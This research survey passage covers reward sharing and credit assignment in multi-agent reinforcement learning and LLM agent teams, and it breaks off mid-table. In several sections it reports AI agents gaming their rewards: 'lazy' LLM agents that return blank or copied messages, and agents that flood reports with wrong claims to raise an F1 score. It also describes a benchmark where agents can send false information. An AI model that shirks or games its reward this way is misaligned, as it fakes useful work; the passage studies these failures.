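Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, asked how much of its own reward each agent could keep. They define a game's self-interest level as the largest share, s, that every agent can keep while cooperation remains its best choice whatever the others do. The rest of each agent's reward goes to the other agents in equal parts. For n agents, this corresponds to a sharing weight of

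τ = (1 − s) × n / (n − 1)

and a full team reward means s = 1/n.

In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating gives the other player 3 points and defecting earns the defector 1. The self-interest level is 3/4, or τ = 0.5. At that level, a defector keeps three-quarters of its extra point but loses a quarter of the 3 points the other player would have had, so the gain and the loss are both 0.75. This game needs less sharing than the earlier one because the gain from defecting is smaller compared with the harm. The level is 2/3 for two other standard games: Chicken, in which each player does best by doing the opposite of the other, and Stag Hunt, in which each does best by doing the same.

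In larger groups, how much reward agents must share depends on who affects whom. If the 3 points from cooperating go to the other members in equal parts, an agent can keep 60% of its reward in a group of three, 25% in a group of ten and only 3% in a group of a hundred. If instead the agents stand in a ring and each one's cooperation benefits only the next, each agent can keep 75% of its reward, however large the ring is, by passing the other quarter to the one agent whose cooperation helps it. Equal sharing in the same ring would require agents to give up as much as before, because most of the shared reward would go to agents with no influence on the giver. A designer who knows which agents affect each other may therefore need much less sharing than the usual formula suggests.

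Equal sharing also doesn't determine which agents should do what. Willis and colleagues describe a three-player game in which the total reward is highest when exactly two players cooperate. If each player keeps 60% of its reward, any pair of cooperators is stable, but the players have no way to agree on a pair. Unequal transfers can make one assignment of roles the best choice for everyone, though at least one player then keeps only 27% of its reward. Cleanup has the same problem, since a group needs some agents in the river and some in the orchard.

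### The same measure in learned games

Cleanup has no payoff table from which to calculate the self-interest level, so Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated it by training agents, each with its own neural network. They started with one agent and added others one at a time until there were seven, rewarding each only for what it earned. They then increased sharing in nine steps, training the agents for 9,000 episodes at each step. Their estimate was the largest share of its own reward that each agent could keep without the group's total being significantly worse than the best total at any step.

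The test was deliberately hard because it started with selfish agents. If even they switch to cooperating, the incentive is probably strong enough to overcome selfish habits.

In one of the games, a version of Harvest called Commons Harvest, groups of two to four agents harvested sustainably without sharing rewards, but groups of five or more ran out of apples. In a larger group, each agent bears a smaller share of the future loss caused by its own picking. The next table shows the results for groups of seven as sharing increased, with totals averaged over five runs.

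| Value of own point relative to another agent's | Share kept | τ | Commons Harvest total | Clean Up total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 0.78 | 295 ± 171 | 3,646 ± 416 |
| 2.5 | 29% | 0.82 | 540 ± 45 | 4,173 ± 374 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.88 | 510 ± 48 | 4,613 ± 439 |
| 1.67 | 22% | 0.91 | 524 ± 30 | 4,289 ± 674 |

Willis and colleagues put the self-interest level between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up. If the agents' original rewards were uncorrelated and equally variable, sharing at the lower ends of these ranges would give correlations of +0.82 and +0.90 between any two agents' shared rewards. The difference between the games is uncertain. In Clean Up, the total reward at a level of 0.29 counted as significantly worse (p = 0.06) only because the researchers used a threshold of 0.1. With the more usual threshold of 0.05, both games would have had the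 same range.

Sharing rewards changed how the agents divided the work. In one recording of Clean Up without sharing, three agents cleaned the river at the start, left when apples appeared, and returned only when the apples stopped growing. After training with sharing, one of the three cleaned full-time and picked no apples.

The amount of sharing needed also depended on the agents' history. Agents that had learned to play, but only alone, could learn to cooperate with slightly less sharing than the estimated level, though more slowly. This is roughly what one would expect from Deutsch's "crude law."

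Sharing rewards did not help in a third game, Externality Mushrooms, and if anything made performance slightly worse. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow, so even a selfish agent gains in the long run by eating the kind that rewards everyone. Agents that began in the full group of five never learned this, but agents that began alone and were gradually joined by others did. The difficulty was in learning a delayed effect of their own actions.

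### Self, team and system

An agent may also belong to a small team within a larger group. In *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) gave each agent a "credo", three weights that add up to 1 and apply to the agent's own reward, its team's average reward and the whole system's average reward. They tried 21 combinations of weights in Cleanup, with six agents in three teams of two, and trained the agents eight times with each combination.

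Entirely selfish agents earned the least, but agents that shared all their rewards with the whole system did not earn the most, as the table shows. The correlations again depend on the assumption that the original rewards were uncorrelated and equally variable.

| Self / team / system | Correlation with teammate | Correlation with others | Average reward per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 / 1 | +1 | +1 | 230.3 |
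| 0.2 / 0 / 0.8 | +0.80 | +0.80 | 305.5 |
| 0.2 / 0.8 / 0 | +0.92 | 0 | 299.4 |
| 0.4 / 0.6 / 0 | +0.72 | 0 | 249.8 |

The two best settings in the table earned almost the same, although one linked each agent's reward to those of all five other agents and the other linked it only to its teammate's. Both earned at least 30% more than full sharing. So the correlation between rewards does not predict performance well here.

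The division of labour explains the results better. In a typical run with full sharing, four agents cleaned and two picked, and the pickers collected just over 700 apples each. When each agent's own reward had a weight of 0.2, two cleaned and four picked, and the pickers collected about 600 each. (That is an average of 400 across all six agents, so the other runs presumably went less well.) In the setting with strong teams, two of the three teams each settled on one cleaner and one picker. Both members of the third team picked, taking advantage of the others' cleaning, but the group still had the two cleaners it needed. With a team weight of 0.6, only one team divided the work properly, and the river had fewer than two full-time cleaners.

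Under full sharing, the surplus cleaners had a reason to pick apples, since this would have raised everyone's reward, but they did not learn to do it. Each agent gets one-sixth of a point for every apple under full sharing, whoever picks it. With a weight of 0.2 on its own reward, an agent gets one-third of a point for its own apple and 0.13 for anyone else's, so it can more easily tell when picking raises its reward. Radke and colleagues suggest that credit assignment gets harder as more agents share a reward, though they did not test this explanation separately.

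Their best setting is the general sharing rule with τ = 0.8, under which an agent's own point counts 2.5 times as much as another's. Willis and colleagues later got a similar result with a different method and seven agents. Two experiments are too few to generalize from, but they suggest that Cleanup needs a great deal of sharing and may not need full sharing.

Radke and colleagues also tested 25 agents, in five teams, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with changing partners. With full sharing, every agent cooperated with every other. When agents shared rewards only within teams, nearly all of them also learned to cooperate with outsiders, whose rewards they did not share. This is more cooperation than the link between their goals would predict. The effect was strongest when agents gave up little reward by cooperating, and the researchers suspect that good experiences with teammates made cooperation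 easier to learn in general.

The best weights may change as agents learn. Radke and colleagues propose adjusting the credo during training, and *Learning to Learn Group Alignment* (2023) develops a framework for doing this automatically.

### Whether to share everything

If a designer wants the highest total reward, a team reward matches that aim exactly. Any smaller amount of sharing still rewards some actions that lower the total. Suppose an agent counts its own points 2.5 times as much as other agents' points. It gains from taking an apple whenever the others lose fewer than 2.5 apples in total as a result. With a team reward, it gains only if they lose less than one. Partial sharing may do little harm in Cleanup and much more in a game with many small opportunities like this.

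The argument for partial sharing is that it helps agents learn. It gives an agent a clearer signal about the results of its own actions than a fully shared reward does, and it can help a group settle into distinct roles. Hughes and colleagues add that a group reward can produce "lazy" agents, which collect rewards that others earn, and that the problem worsens as the group grows. Agents trained with a group reward may also adapt too closely to the particular agents they train with.

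Radke and colleagues found that full sharing caused a large loss, while Willis and colleagues found only small differences once sharing had passed the level needed for cooperation. The training methods may explain the disagreement. Radke and colleagues kept the reward weights fixed throughout training, but Willis and colleagues taught the agents to pick and clean before introducing any sharing. OpenAI's gradual increase in team spirit followed a similar logic. A designer could reasonably start with partial sharing, increase it once the agents have learned the basic skills, and then check whether a full team reward still improves the total.

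### Preferences about how rewards are divided

Averaging makes an agent gain whenever others gain. Another approach is to reward or penalise the agent for how the rewards are divided. In psychology, a person's social value orientation is their preference about how to divide resources between themselves and others. According to *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023), this can range from wanting to outdo other people to caring only about other people's benefit.

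McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, expressed the preference as an angle. They compared an agent's reward with the average reward of the others, so that 0° means the agent gets everything, 45° means equal rewards and 90° means the others get everything. Each agent had a target angle and lost reward in proportion to its distance from the target:

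new reward = own reward − w × |target angle − actual angle|

The weight w sets the strength of the preference. With a target of 45°, another agent's gain reduces the penalty for an agent that is ahead and increases it for one that is behind. With a target of 90°, another agent's gain never increases the penalty.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. In some populations all the agents had the same target, and in others the targets varied around an average. Equality runs from 0, where one agent gets everything, to 1.

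| Target angles | HarvestPatch total | Equality | Cleanup total | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Varied, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

A target of equal rewards barely increased the total reward in Cleanup. This is not very surprising, because the angle is the same whether everyone earns a little or a lot. When every agent had a target of 90°, they could not all meet it, because they could not all earn less than the others. Most ended up cleaning the river while a few collected the apples.

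The varied populations avoided much of this inequality. In these populations, agents with higher targets cleaned more waste and were more likely to go to the river while apples remained. In HarvestPatch, they more often left the last apple in a patch and kept further away from other agents. McKee and colleagues credit diversity for the better results, but they did not train a population in which every agent had a target of 75°, so some of the improvement may have come from the less extreme average. They did test both uniform and varied populations at an average of 45°, and the varied ones did only slightly better in Cleanup, with a total of 6 compared with 1.

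Hughes and colleagues instead gave agents an aversion to inequality, based on an economic model of human fairness:

new reward = own reward − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which the agent is ahead)

They loosely call the first penalty envy and the second guilt. Agents rarely earn points at the same moment, so the comparison uses running totals in which older rewards gradually count for less.

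Guilt creates a positive link, since an agent that is ahead gains when the others catch up. It worked well in Cleanup, where groups of five guilty agents usually had two that cleaned consistently. But most of the group had to receive the penalty, because selfish agents could easily exploit guilty ones. Guilt helped much less in Harvest, where which agent is ahead at a given moment depends heavily on where the apples are.

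Envy creates a negative link. In a group of five with α = 5, the value that worked best, an agent that is behind loses 1.25 points for every point by which another moves further ahead. Even so, a single envious agent was enough to make a group of five harvest sustainably. It fined agents that took too many apples, and they learned to hold back. This is obstruction, much as Deutsch would have predicted, but in Harvest the group benefits when someone obstructs an efficient picker. However, the fines destroyed a large part of what the group earned. In Cleanup envy did not help, since fining a picker doesn't teach it to clean.

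Both penalties worked partly because they arrived early. An agent that overpicks may not see the damage for hundreds of steps, but it gets ahead of the others immediately. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefits disappeared.

### When rewards change size

A designer may link agents' goals in the right way at the start, but that link may not last if the rewards change because prices rise, sensors wear out or someone revises the scoring. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, tested how such changes affect peer incentives, in which agents reward or penalise one another for their behaviour.

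In one such method, MATE, agents exchange tokens worth a fixed number of points. In the prisoner's dilemma that Altmann and colleagues use, two cooperators get −1 each, two defectors get −2 each, a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator gets −3. With one-point tokens, two cooperators each gain 2 points, while a lone defector loses 1 point to the cooperator. Cooperating is then at least as good as defecting, whatever the other player does.

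If all the original payoffs double but the tokens stay the same, cooperating is better only when the other player also cooperates. If the payoffs become four times as large, defecting is always better. The underlying game has not changed, but the incentive is now too small to make cooperating the better choice.

Altmann and colleagues trained agents on the prisoner's dilemma, two coin-collecting games and a version of Harvest with twelve agents. During training they made the rewards grow steadily to about five times their original size, shrink to about 2%, jump in steps, or rise and fall. Cooperation under MATE fell in every case except Harvest with steadily growing rewards, and sometimes ended up lower than among agents with no incentives. The token calculation doesn't explain why cooperation fell when rewards shrank.

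LIO, a method in which agents learn what incentives to offer, still did well in the coin game with four players but did worse in the other games. Inequity aversion failed in the prisoner's dilemma even before the payoffs were rescaled, so rescaling can't explain all of its poor results.

The researchers' own method, DRIVE, kept cooperation near its original level, except for brief dips when the rewards came close to zero. Agents exchange the differences between their rewards, which in the prisoner's dilemma effectively swaps the payoffs of a lone defector and a lone cooperator. These differences grow and shrink with the rewards. But the method relies on agents reporting their rewards truthfully, and a false report could penalise an agent that had cooperated.

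Averaging rewards is less sensitive to their scale. Willis and colleagues show that multiplying everyone's rewards by the same number leaves the self-interest level unchanged. With social value orientation, the penalty depends only on the angle, so it becomes smaller relative to the rewards as they grow.

Averaging can still fail if the rewards change unequally. When one player's rewards triple in Willis and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, the share of its own reward that each player can keep falls from 3/4 to 1/2, which is a full team reward for two players. If τ stayed at 0.5, the player with the larger rewards would gain 2.25 by defecting and lose only 0.75 through its share of the other player's reward.

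Changing the scale of rewards can disrupt learning even when the incentives stay the same. In *After Cooperation Is Learned*, Hao, Yue and colleagues (2026) started with agents that already cooperated in a two-player trading game and continued their training with rewards at different scales. At a quarter of the normal scale, 2 of 60 runs lost cooperation, compared with 30 at the normal scale and all 60 at four times the normal scale.

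The cause was mostly how the networks learned. Part of each network chose actions and part estimated future reward, and the two parts shared some layers. Larger rewards led to larger corrections to the estimates, which also changed the layers used to choose actions. When the researchers prevented the corrections from changing those layers, only 4 of 60 runs lost cooperation at the largest scale.

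The result depended on the training method as well as the game. In a small version of Cleanup, 11 of 20 runs with the shared layers lost cooperation at four times the normal scale, and none did at lower scales. With Adam, another common method of adjusting the network, every run in that game lost cooperation at every scale, including those that made no estimates of future reward. A designer who continues training a cooperative group therefore has to keep checking the group's behaviour, even if nobody has changed the reward formula.

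## Shared rewards when no one can see who helped

In Cleanup, an agent that cleans the river gives up apples, so without shared rewards it has a good reason not to help. In other tasks, the helper loses nothing by helping and gains as much from it as anyone else. Agents may still fail to help in these tasks, because they first have to learn through training that helping is worth something.

### One key for two doors

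*The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2026) presents a task of this kind on a four-by-four grid. Two agents each have a locked door, but there is only one key.

1. One agent finds the key, carries it to its own door and opens the door, which earns it 0.5.
2. It drops the key, which it no longer needs.
3. The other agent finds the key and opens its own door, which earns it 0.5.
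4. Both agents receive a further 1.0, and the episode ends.

The agent that opens its door first therefore ends up with 1.5 if it drops the key and the other agent uses it, and 0.5 if it keeps the key. The agents have 150 steps, and each sees only the nine squares around it. An agent that finds the key can't tell whether anyone has already used it, so Malenfant and Richards call dropping it a "hidden gift". They took the idea from Indigenous peoples of the North American plains, who left goods at effigies for strangers who would never know who had helped them.

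The link between the agents' goals is positive, since neither can get the larger reward unless the other opens its door. But the rewards they collect may be negatively correlated. Suppose that whenever the agents don't both succeed, exactly one of them opens its door, and that each is equally likely to be the one. If they never both succeed, their rewards have a correlation of −1, because whoever gets the key earns 0.5 and the other earns nothing. (Episodes in which neither door opens would make this less negative.) The correlation rises to zero when they both succeed in 4% of episodes, and to +0.85 when they both succeed in half. Agents that haven't yet learned to help may therefore have much the same experience as rivals competing for a key, which is a problem for the assumption that agents perceive the link between their goals.

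Malenfant and Richards tried nine training methods, all with some memory of earlier steps. The simplest was a plain policy-gradient method. IPPO also limits how far a policy can change in one update, and MAPPO adds a shared estimate of future reward. VDN, QMIX and QTRAN combine the agents' separate estimates into one for the team. COMA compares each action with the alternatives the agent had, MAVEN encourages more varied exploration, and SAF lets agents communicate through a learned channel. The researchers ran each method ten times, with 10,000 episodes in each of 32 parallel copies of the game.

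After training with any of the nine methods, the agents opened both doors less often than agents that acted at random. Malenfant and Richards give the success rates only in charts, and the scale for this experiment stops at about 6%. Agents trained with VDN, QMIX, QTRAN and MAVEN stopped dropping the key altogether. Agents trained with MAPPO, IPPO and SAF did learn to open their own doors, but MAPPO and SAF agents hardly ever let go of the key afterwards.

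Some of these failures may have little to do with hidden help. In a version with one agent and one door, a Deep Q-Network never got above 50% success, despite an extensive search for better settings. VDN, QMIX and QTRAN build on the same kind of learning, so they may be poor at tasks with delayed rewards. The policy-gradient and PPO agents could learn the one-door version, so their failure with two doors is more informative about the effect of hidden help.

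A rough calculation suggests why agents learn to keep the key. Suppose that early in training the other agent uses a dropped key only 5% of the time, and takes 50 steps to do so. With a discount factor of 0.99, dropping the key is then worth only about 0.03, because the recipient usually wastes the help, as in Pong. Dropping the key before opening one's own door puts 0.5 at risk. An untrained agent drops the key both before and after opening its own door, so its experience will mostly discourage dropping it at all.

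### What made learning possible

The researchers first told each agent whether its own door was open and whether it was holding the key. They tested four of the methods this way, and none did better than random. They then told each agent what action it had just taken. The policy-gradient agents now opened both doors far more often than random agents, while agents trained with COMA, MAPPO and QMIX still failed.

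This remedy is surprising because it tells an agent nothing about what the other one did. The agent that picks up the key still can't know that it received help. But the agent that dropped the key now has a record of dropping it, which its memory can connect with the later reward. The agents had lacked a way to tell which of their own actions helped, which is the third assumption behind applying Deutsch's theory to agents. Giving them one past action was enough, and giving them their last eight worked about as well, but shuffling those eight reduced success almost to zero.

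Malenfant and Richards don't report a version in which each agent is told when the other drops the key. Without one, it is hard to say how much of the difficulty comes from the help being hidden and how much from the long chain of steps between helping and being rewarded.

With only the individual rewards, the agents never succeeded together. With only the collective reward, which gives the two agents' rewards a correlation of +1, they succeeded much less often than with both kinds. The small reward for opening one's own door evidently taught the agents a skill they needed before they could help each other, much as individual rewards did for OpenAI Five. An extra reward of 1 for dropping the key at the right moment made learning faster, though the agents still had trouble. A penalty for holding on to the key after opening the door backfired, as the agents seemed to avoid the key altogether.

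Even the successful agents had very uneven results. The value of dropping the key depends on what the other agent will do with it, which changes as that agent learns. Malenfant and Richards therefore derived an extra term for the training update that estimates how the collective reward changes as the agents' policies change. The full version needs access to the other agent's policy. In a simpler version, which they call "self-correction", each agent uses its own policy in place of the other's, since the two agents have the same job.

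In runs of 26,000 episodes, policy-gradient agents reached fairly high success rates with or without the self-correction term, on a chart that goes up to about 60%. Self-correction gave steadier results than leaving it out or using LOLA, an older method that accounts for the other agent's learning but needs access to that agent's policy. When the researchers reversed the term's sign, the agents competed for the key and avoided dropping it.

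Self-correction works only if the designer can separate the collective reward from the individual ones. Its derivation also assumes an episode in which both doors opened, so it may help agents keep cooperating without explaining how they start. The researchers also don't know why the methods based on PPO kept failing, though they suspect the limit PPO places on each update.

Hidden help also rules out most of the responses Deutsch described, because an agent can't like, imitate or repay an action it never observed. His "crude law" predicts that one act of help will lead to another, but here there is no obvious way for that to happen. People can get around this by agreeing in advance to leave things for each other, and Malenfant and Richards suggest that agents able to communicate might do the same.

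### Ten agents and one number

Even when nothing is hidden, a team reward can make it hard to tell which actions help. Suppose ten agents each work or stay idle with equal probability, and the team reward is the number who work. One agent's choice changes the reward by 1, while the other nine contribute between 0 and 9, with an average of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5.

The agent therefore gets 5.5 on average when it works and 4.5 when it doesn't. But if it compares one episode of each kind, the idle episode has the higher reward 24% of the time, and the two are equal 17% of the time.

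The team reward still favours working on average, so enough experience solves the problem. The agent needs about 36 episodes for the difference of 1 to reach two standard errors, and about 400 in a team of a hundred. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) similarly shows that the variance of a shared training signal grows in proportion to team size. People who share one bonus across a large department face the same difficulty, although they can usually see what their colleagues are doing.

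### Paying for the difference an agent makes

A difference reward removes the variation that the other agents cause:

difference reward = team reward − team reward if this agent had done nothing

If six agents work, including this one, the team reward is 6. Without this agent it would have been 5, so the agent receives 1. An idle agent receives 0, whatever the others do. One episode of working and one of idling are now enough to show that working is better. The incentive also stays the same. The agent can't affect the part that the formula subtracts, so any action that raises the team reward by a point raises the agent's difference reward by a point.

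In this example, the correlation between two agents' rewards falls from +1 to zero. By Deutsch's definition, the agents are no longer interdependent. Yet each agent gains exactly as much as before by doing what is best for the team.

Difference rewards do poorly when agents' work overlaps. An alternative is the Shapley value, which averages what each agent adds to the team over every possible order in which the agents could join one at a time. The table shows how the rules divide a team reward of 1 between two agents, A and B.

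| Situation | Team reward | Difference reward | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A's work mattered | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Both did the same work, and either would have been enough | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| The team needed both | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

When two agents duplicate each other's work, the difference reward gives both nothing. This is right in that either one could have stopped without hurting the team, but if both stop, the team loses everything. Dropping the key belongs in the last row, because the team would lose the collective reward without it.

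The main difficulty with these methods is finding out what would have happened without a given agent. If the team reward comes from a simple formula, this takes a little arithmetic. If it comes from a game, the designer has to replay the game without each agent, which means ten extra runs for every real one in a team of ten. An exact Shapley value would need results for all 1,024 possible subsets of that team. Events in the physical world often can't be replayed. The designer also has to decide what "doing nothing" means, since an agent that stands still may block a doorway.

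Deshmukh and colleagues discuss a 2001 variant by Wolpert and Tumer that avoids this last question. It subtracts the average team reward over the actions the agent might have taken, so in the example an agent gets +0.5 for working and −0.5 for staying idle.

COMA estimates a comparison of this kind with a neural network instead of replaying the game. This requires fewer runs, but the network has to learn the value of many combinations of actions, about 60 million for ten agents with six actions each. COMA was also one of the methods that failed on the key task, probably in part because a network can't learn the value of a dropped key if the agents hardly ever use one. For language models, *The Trace Is the State* (2026) proposes the more direct approach of replacing one message, letting the rest of the team continue from there, and observing the reward.

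For teams whose agents act in a fixed order, Deshmukh and colleagues estimate each agent's contribution from existing runs. They model the team reward as the sum of the agents' separate contributions and use the agents' current policies to simulate how later agents would have responded to a different action. This requires no extra reward calculations. In a test problem with sixteen agents, the error in the estimated credit was one-thirtieth as large as with a shared reward. When they trained teams of language models, the reward lost during training was 17% lower on science questions than with the best comparable method, and 61% lower on Python programming than with a shared reward. The basic model can't represent actions that help only in combination, so they also tested a version that includes pairs of actions.

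### Language models that stop contributing

Language models trained as a team may also leave most of the work to one member. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied ReMA, a system in which two copies of a model take turns on a mathematics problem. One plans and checks progress, and the other does the calculations. Both receive the same reward, based only on the final answer.

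The researchers measured each message's influence by blocking the model's attention to it and recording how much the model's predictions for the next message changed. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During training, the calculating agent's influence fell almost to zero, and the agent often returned a blank message or repeated what the planner had written. The team's score on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, fell from 75.0% before training to 74.4% afterward. Instructions telling the agents not to give trivial replies raised the score to 75.6%, but the calculating agent still had less influence than before training.

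Zhang and colleagues call this "lazy" behaviour. It resembles social loafing in people, but these agents don't get tired, and their reward doesn't penalise effort. The researchers trace the problem to the training formula, which divides each conversation's update by its number of turns. If a two-turn and a four-turn conversation both reach the right answer, each turn counts for a half in the shorter one and a quarter in the longer one. Conversations with a passive agent tended to be shorter early in training, so the formula reinforced them more strongly.

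This explanation is probably incomplete. By the same arithmetic, the formula should also penalise short failed conversations more, although Zhang and colleagues argue that it penalises them less. Removing the division reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it, so they added a reward for influencing the next message, averaged over similar messages so that the exact wording mattered less. They also let the calculating agent discard its earlier work and start again, and rewarded it when this made a correct answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.

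With all three changes, a model with 7 billion parameters averaged 58.4% on seven mathematics tests. The original team averaged 52.0%, which was worse than the 55.1% for one agent trained alone. When the researchers left out the reward for influence, the score on one of the tests, OlympiadBench, fell from 52.3% to 45.3%, a larger drop than for either of the other changes. The reward for a correct final answer is still necessary, because a misleading message can also influence what comes next.

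Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, applied a difference reward to a similar pair, a "Thinker" that writes reasoning and a "Solver" that gives the answer. They also had the Solver answer without the Thinker's reasoning, and based the Thinker's reward on the difference between the Solver's results with and without it. If the Solver does equally well alone, the Thinker gets no credit. They couldn't do the same for the Solver, because without it there is no answer to score.

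On MATH500, this method beat a shared reward for all four models in the main comparison, but only by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points. Results on other tests were mixed. On AMC23, which has just 40 questions, one model scored 35%, compared with 20% under a shared reward, while another scored 45%, compared with 57.5%. The method also used extra calls to the program that checks answers, so the comparison isn't quite equal.

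A team reward can also produce too many contributions. In *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, He, Cai and colleagues (2026) had copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, search a set of documents for statements that contradict each other. They trained the group on its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of reported contradictions that are real) with recall (the share of real contradictions that the group reports). The table gives results for four agents, in percent.

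| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3 | 6.2 | 10.5 |
| Each agent's own success | 12.2 | 5.5 | 7.7 |
| Team reward | 15.3 | 8.3 | 10.9 |
| Shapley credit | 58.4 | 9.2 | 15.9 |

Under the team reward, the agents reported many more contradictions, and most of them were wrong. The scoring rule partly explains this. He and colleagues prove that one more claim raises the expected F1 score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score. At an F1 of 10.5%, reporting any claim with more than about a 5% chance of being right therefore raises the expected score. But the agents could have earned more reward by being careful, as those trained with Shapley credit did. A team reward spreads the penalty for a wrong claim over all the agents, while Shapley credit assigns it to the agent that made the claim.

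Their version also passes half of any positive credit on to the agents whose messages the claim cites, so it rewards help that the recipient acknowledges but would not reward hidden help. With eight agents, the advantage over no training nearly disappeared (an F1 of 20.1% compared with 19.5%), while the team reward lowered the score to 15.8%.

### Rewarding each contribution as well as the result

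Liang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Everyone Contributes!*, combine shared and individual rewards in a system called MAC-SPGG. It takes its name from the public goods game, in which players decide how much to pay into a fund that benefits everyone. Several language models work on a question in turn, and the last one's output is the team's answer. Each model's reward has four parts:

reward = −cost + bonus rate × (own score)² / target + share × final score − penalty if the final score misses the target

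Each model's reward includes a bonus for the quality of its own contribution and a share that depends on the final answer. The model loses some reward based on how much text it generates, and every model receives a penalty if the team fails.

Liang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this reward has a single equilibrium, in which every model contributes and the team succeeds. One condition is that a model must gain more from its share of an extra point in the final score than it gives up to improve its own contribution by a point, however good that contribution already is. In an ordinary public goods game, players gain less from their share than they give up, which tempts them to free-ride. A designer can remove this temptation by raising the share, because a training reward is only a number, whereas an employer would have to pay for the increase. Liang and colleagues also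 assume that every model contributes something of value, which a person might not do.

The researchers tested teams of three small models: Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1-8B and SmolLM2-1.7B. Training adjusted a separate policy that controls how each model generates text. Some teams could read all the earlier contributions, and others could read only the previous one. The next table shows the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

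| Team | Can read | MMLU without → with MAC-SPGG | GSM8K without → with MAC-SPGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SmolLM, Qwen | Previous only | 72 → 78 | 79 → 93 |
| Llama, SmolLM, Qwen | All earlier | 71 → 72 | 77 → 96 |
| Three copies of Qwen | Previous only | 71 → 78 | 77 → 94 |
| Three copies of Qwen | All earlier | 68 → 80 | 74 → 95 |

Much of the very large improvement in mathematics came from undoing the harm of working in a team, because Qwen scored 89% on GSM8K by itself, or 92% with a few worked examples. Seeing more of the others' work didn't always help, since the mixed team did better on MMLU when each model could read only the previous contribution.

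The order of the models mattered more than either. When the smallest model came last and wrote the final answer, the trained teams scored only 44–56% on MMLU and 61–72% on GSM8K. Rewarding contributions can't do much for a team arranged this way.

These comparisons switch the whole system on or off, so they don't show which part of the reward matters or whether a plain team reward would have done as well. The individual bonus makes credit assignment easier because it scores each contribution directly, much as a quiz does for each pupil in a classroom team. It would work less well for an action like dropping a key, which has no value until another agent picks the key up, than it does for written answers.

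### Help under a plain team reward

Individual credit isn't always necessary. In *Avalon-M1*, teams of up to nine copies of one language model learned from a collective reward alone. In teams with at least two specialists, the share of runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% at the start of training to nearly 60% towards the end.

These agents could write and reason from the start, and they could read each other's messages and complete records of each other's work, so help was seldom hidden. Each training update also averaged across 200 to 900 groups of 16 attempts, which reduces the noise in a shared reward. The researchers say their method needed these large batches and may still give some agents too much or too little credit. They counted plans and offers of help but did not measure whether the help was useful, and they had no matching agents trained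 alone for comparison.

The willingness to help also didn't carry over reliably to other situations. At several points in training, the researchers had the model play a public goods game it wasn't trained on. Players contributed 81% of their money on average at step 100, 31% at step 150, and 50–53% near the end of training. When players could punish one another, contributions stayed at 94–97% throughout. Similarly, people's contributions usually decline over repeated rounds unless they can punish those who don't pay.

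In a stag hunt, a hunter can catch a small prize alone or a larger one if enough others join in. The share of agents choosing to join fell from 98% to 56% over training. In their written reasoning, the agents increasingly mentioned the safety of the guaranteed prize and doubted that enough others would join, but their reasoning didn't become more selfish.

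## Language models told to maximise the group's revenue

Unlike teams trained on a shared reward, most LLM agents get their goal from a written instruction, and they may gain nothing by following it. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) studied agents that were told to cooperate but neither lost nor gained anything by helping.

### Free information

Ten copies of one model work for a fictional company for 20 rounds. The company has 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, and each agent starts with different pieces. Each agent always has two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces. Completing a task earns the agent $10,000, and a new task replaces it. If each agent starts with ten pieces, a task requires an average of 3.6 pieces from other agents.

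On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send them and submit tasks as often as it likes for free. The sender keeps a copy of whatever it sends, and a public directory shows who holds each piece. An agent can also send a false value, which halves the recipient's revenue from the task and costs the sender nothing.

The prompt tells every agent to maximise the system's overall revenue and to cooperate. An agent that adopts this goal shares it with the other nine, which is the strongest possible positive link. But its own revenue comes only from its own tasks, so another agent's success adds nothing to it. Under the sharing rule, the instruction corresponds to τ = 1, while the payoffs have τ = 0. Yadav and colleagues call this mismatch the "instruction-utility gap".

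They argue that an agent gains nothing by withholding information, so even a selfish agent has no reason to refuse a request. That is true of a single transfer, but these agents meet repeatedly. An agent that helps may get more help later, and an agent whose partners are willing to trade may get the pieces it needs sooner by withholding information until they offer something in return.

A simple program completes 204 tasks on average by requesting everything it needs, sending everything it is asked for and submitting each task as soon as it can. Yadav and colleagues used that average as the ceiling and ran each of eight models five times.

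They also ran two versions in which software took over part of the exchange. In one, the software requested every missing piece of information, and the agents only had to send pieces and submit tasks. A low score here was meant to reveal a failure to cooperate. In the other, the software answered every request truthfully, and the agents only had to make requests and submit tasks, so a low score was meant to reveal a lack of competence. The next table gives tasks completed as a percentage of the ceiling. The share of requests answered can exceed 100% because it includes information that nobody asked for.

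| Model | Tasks completed | Requests answered | Tasks with automated requests | Tasks with automated sending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
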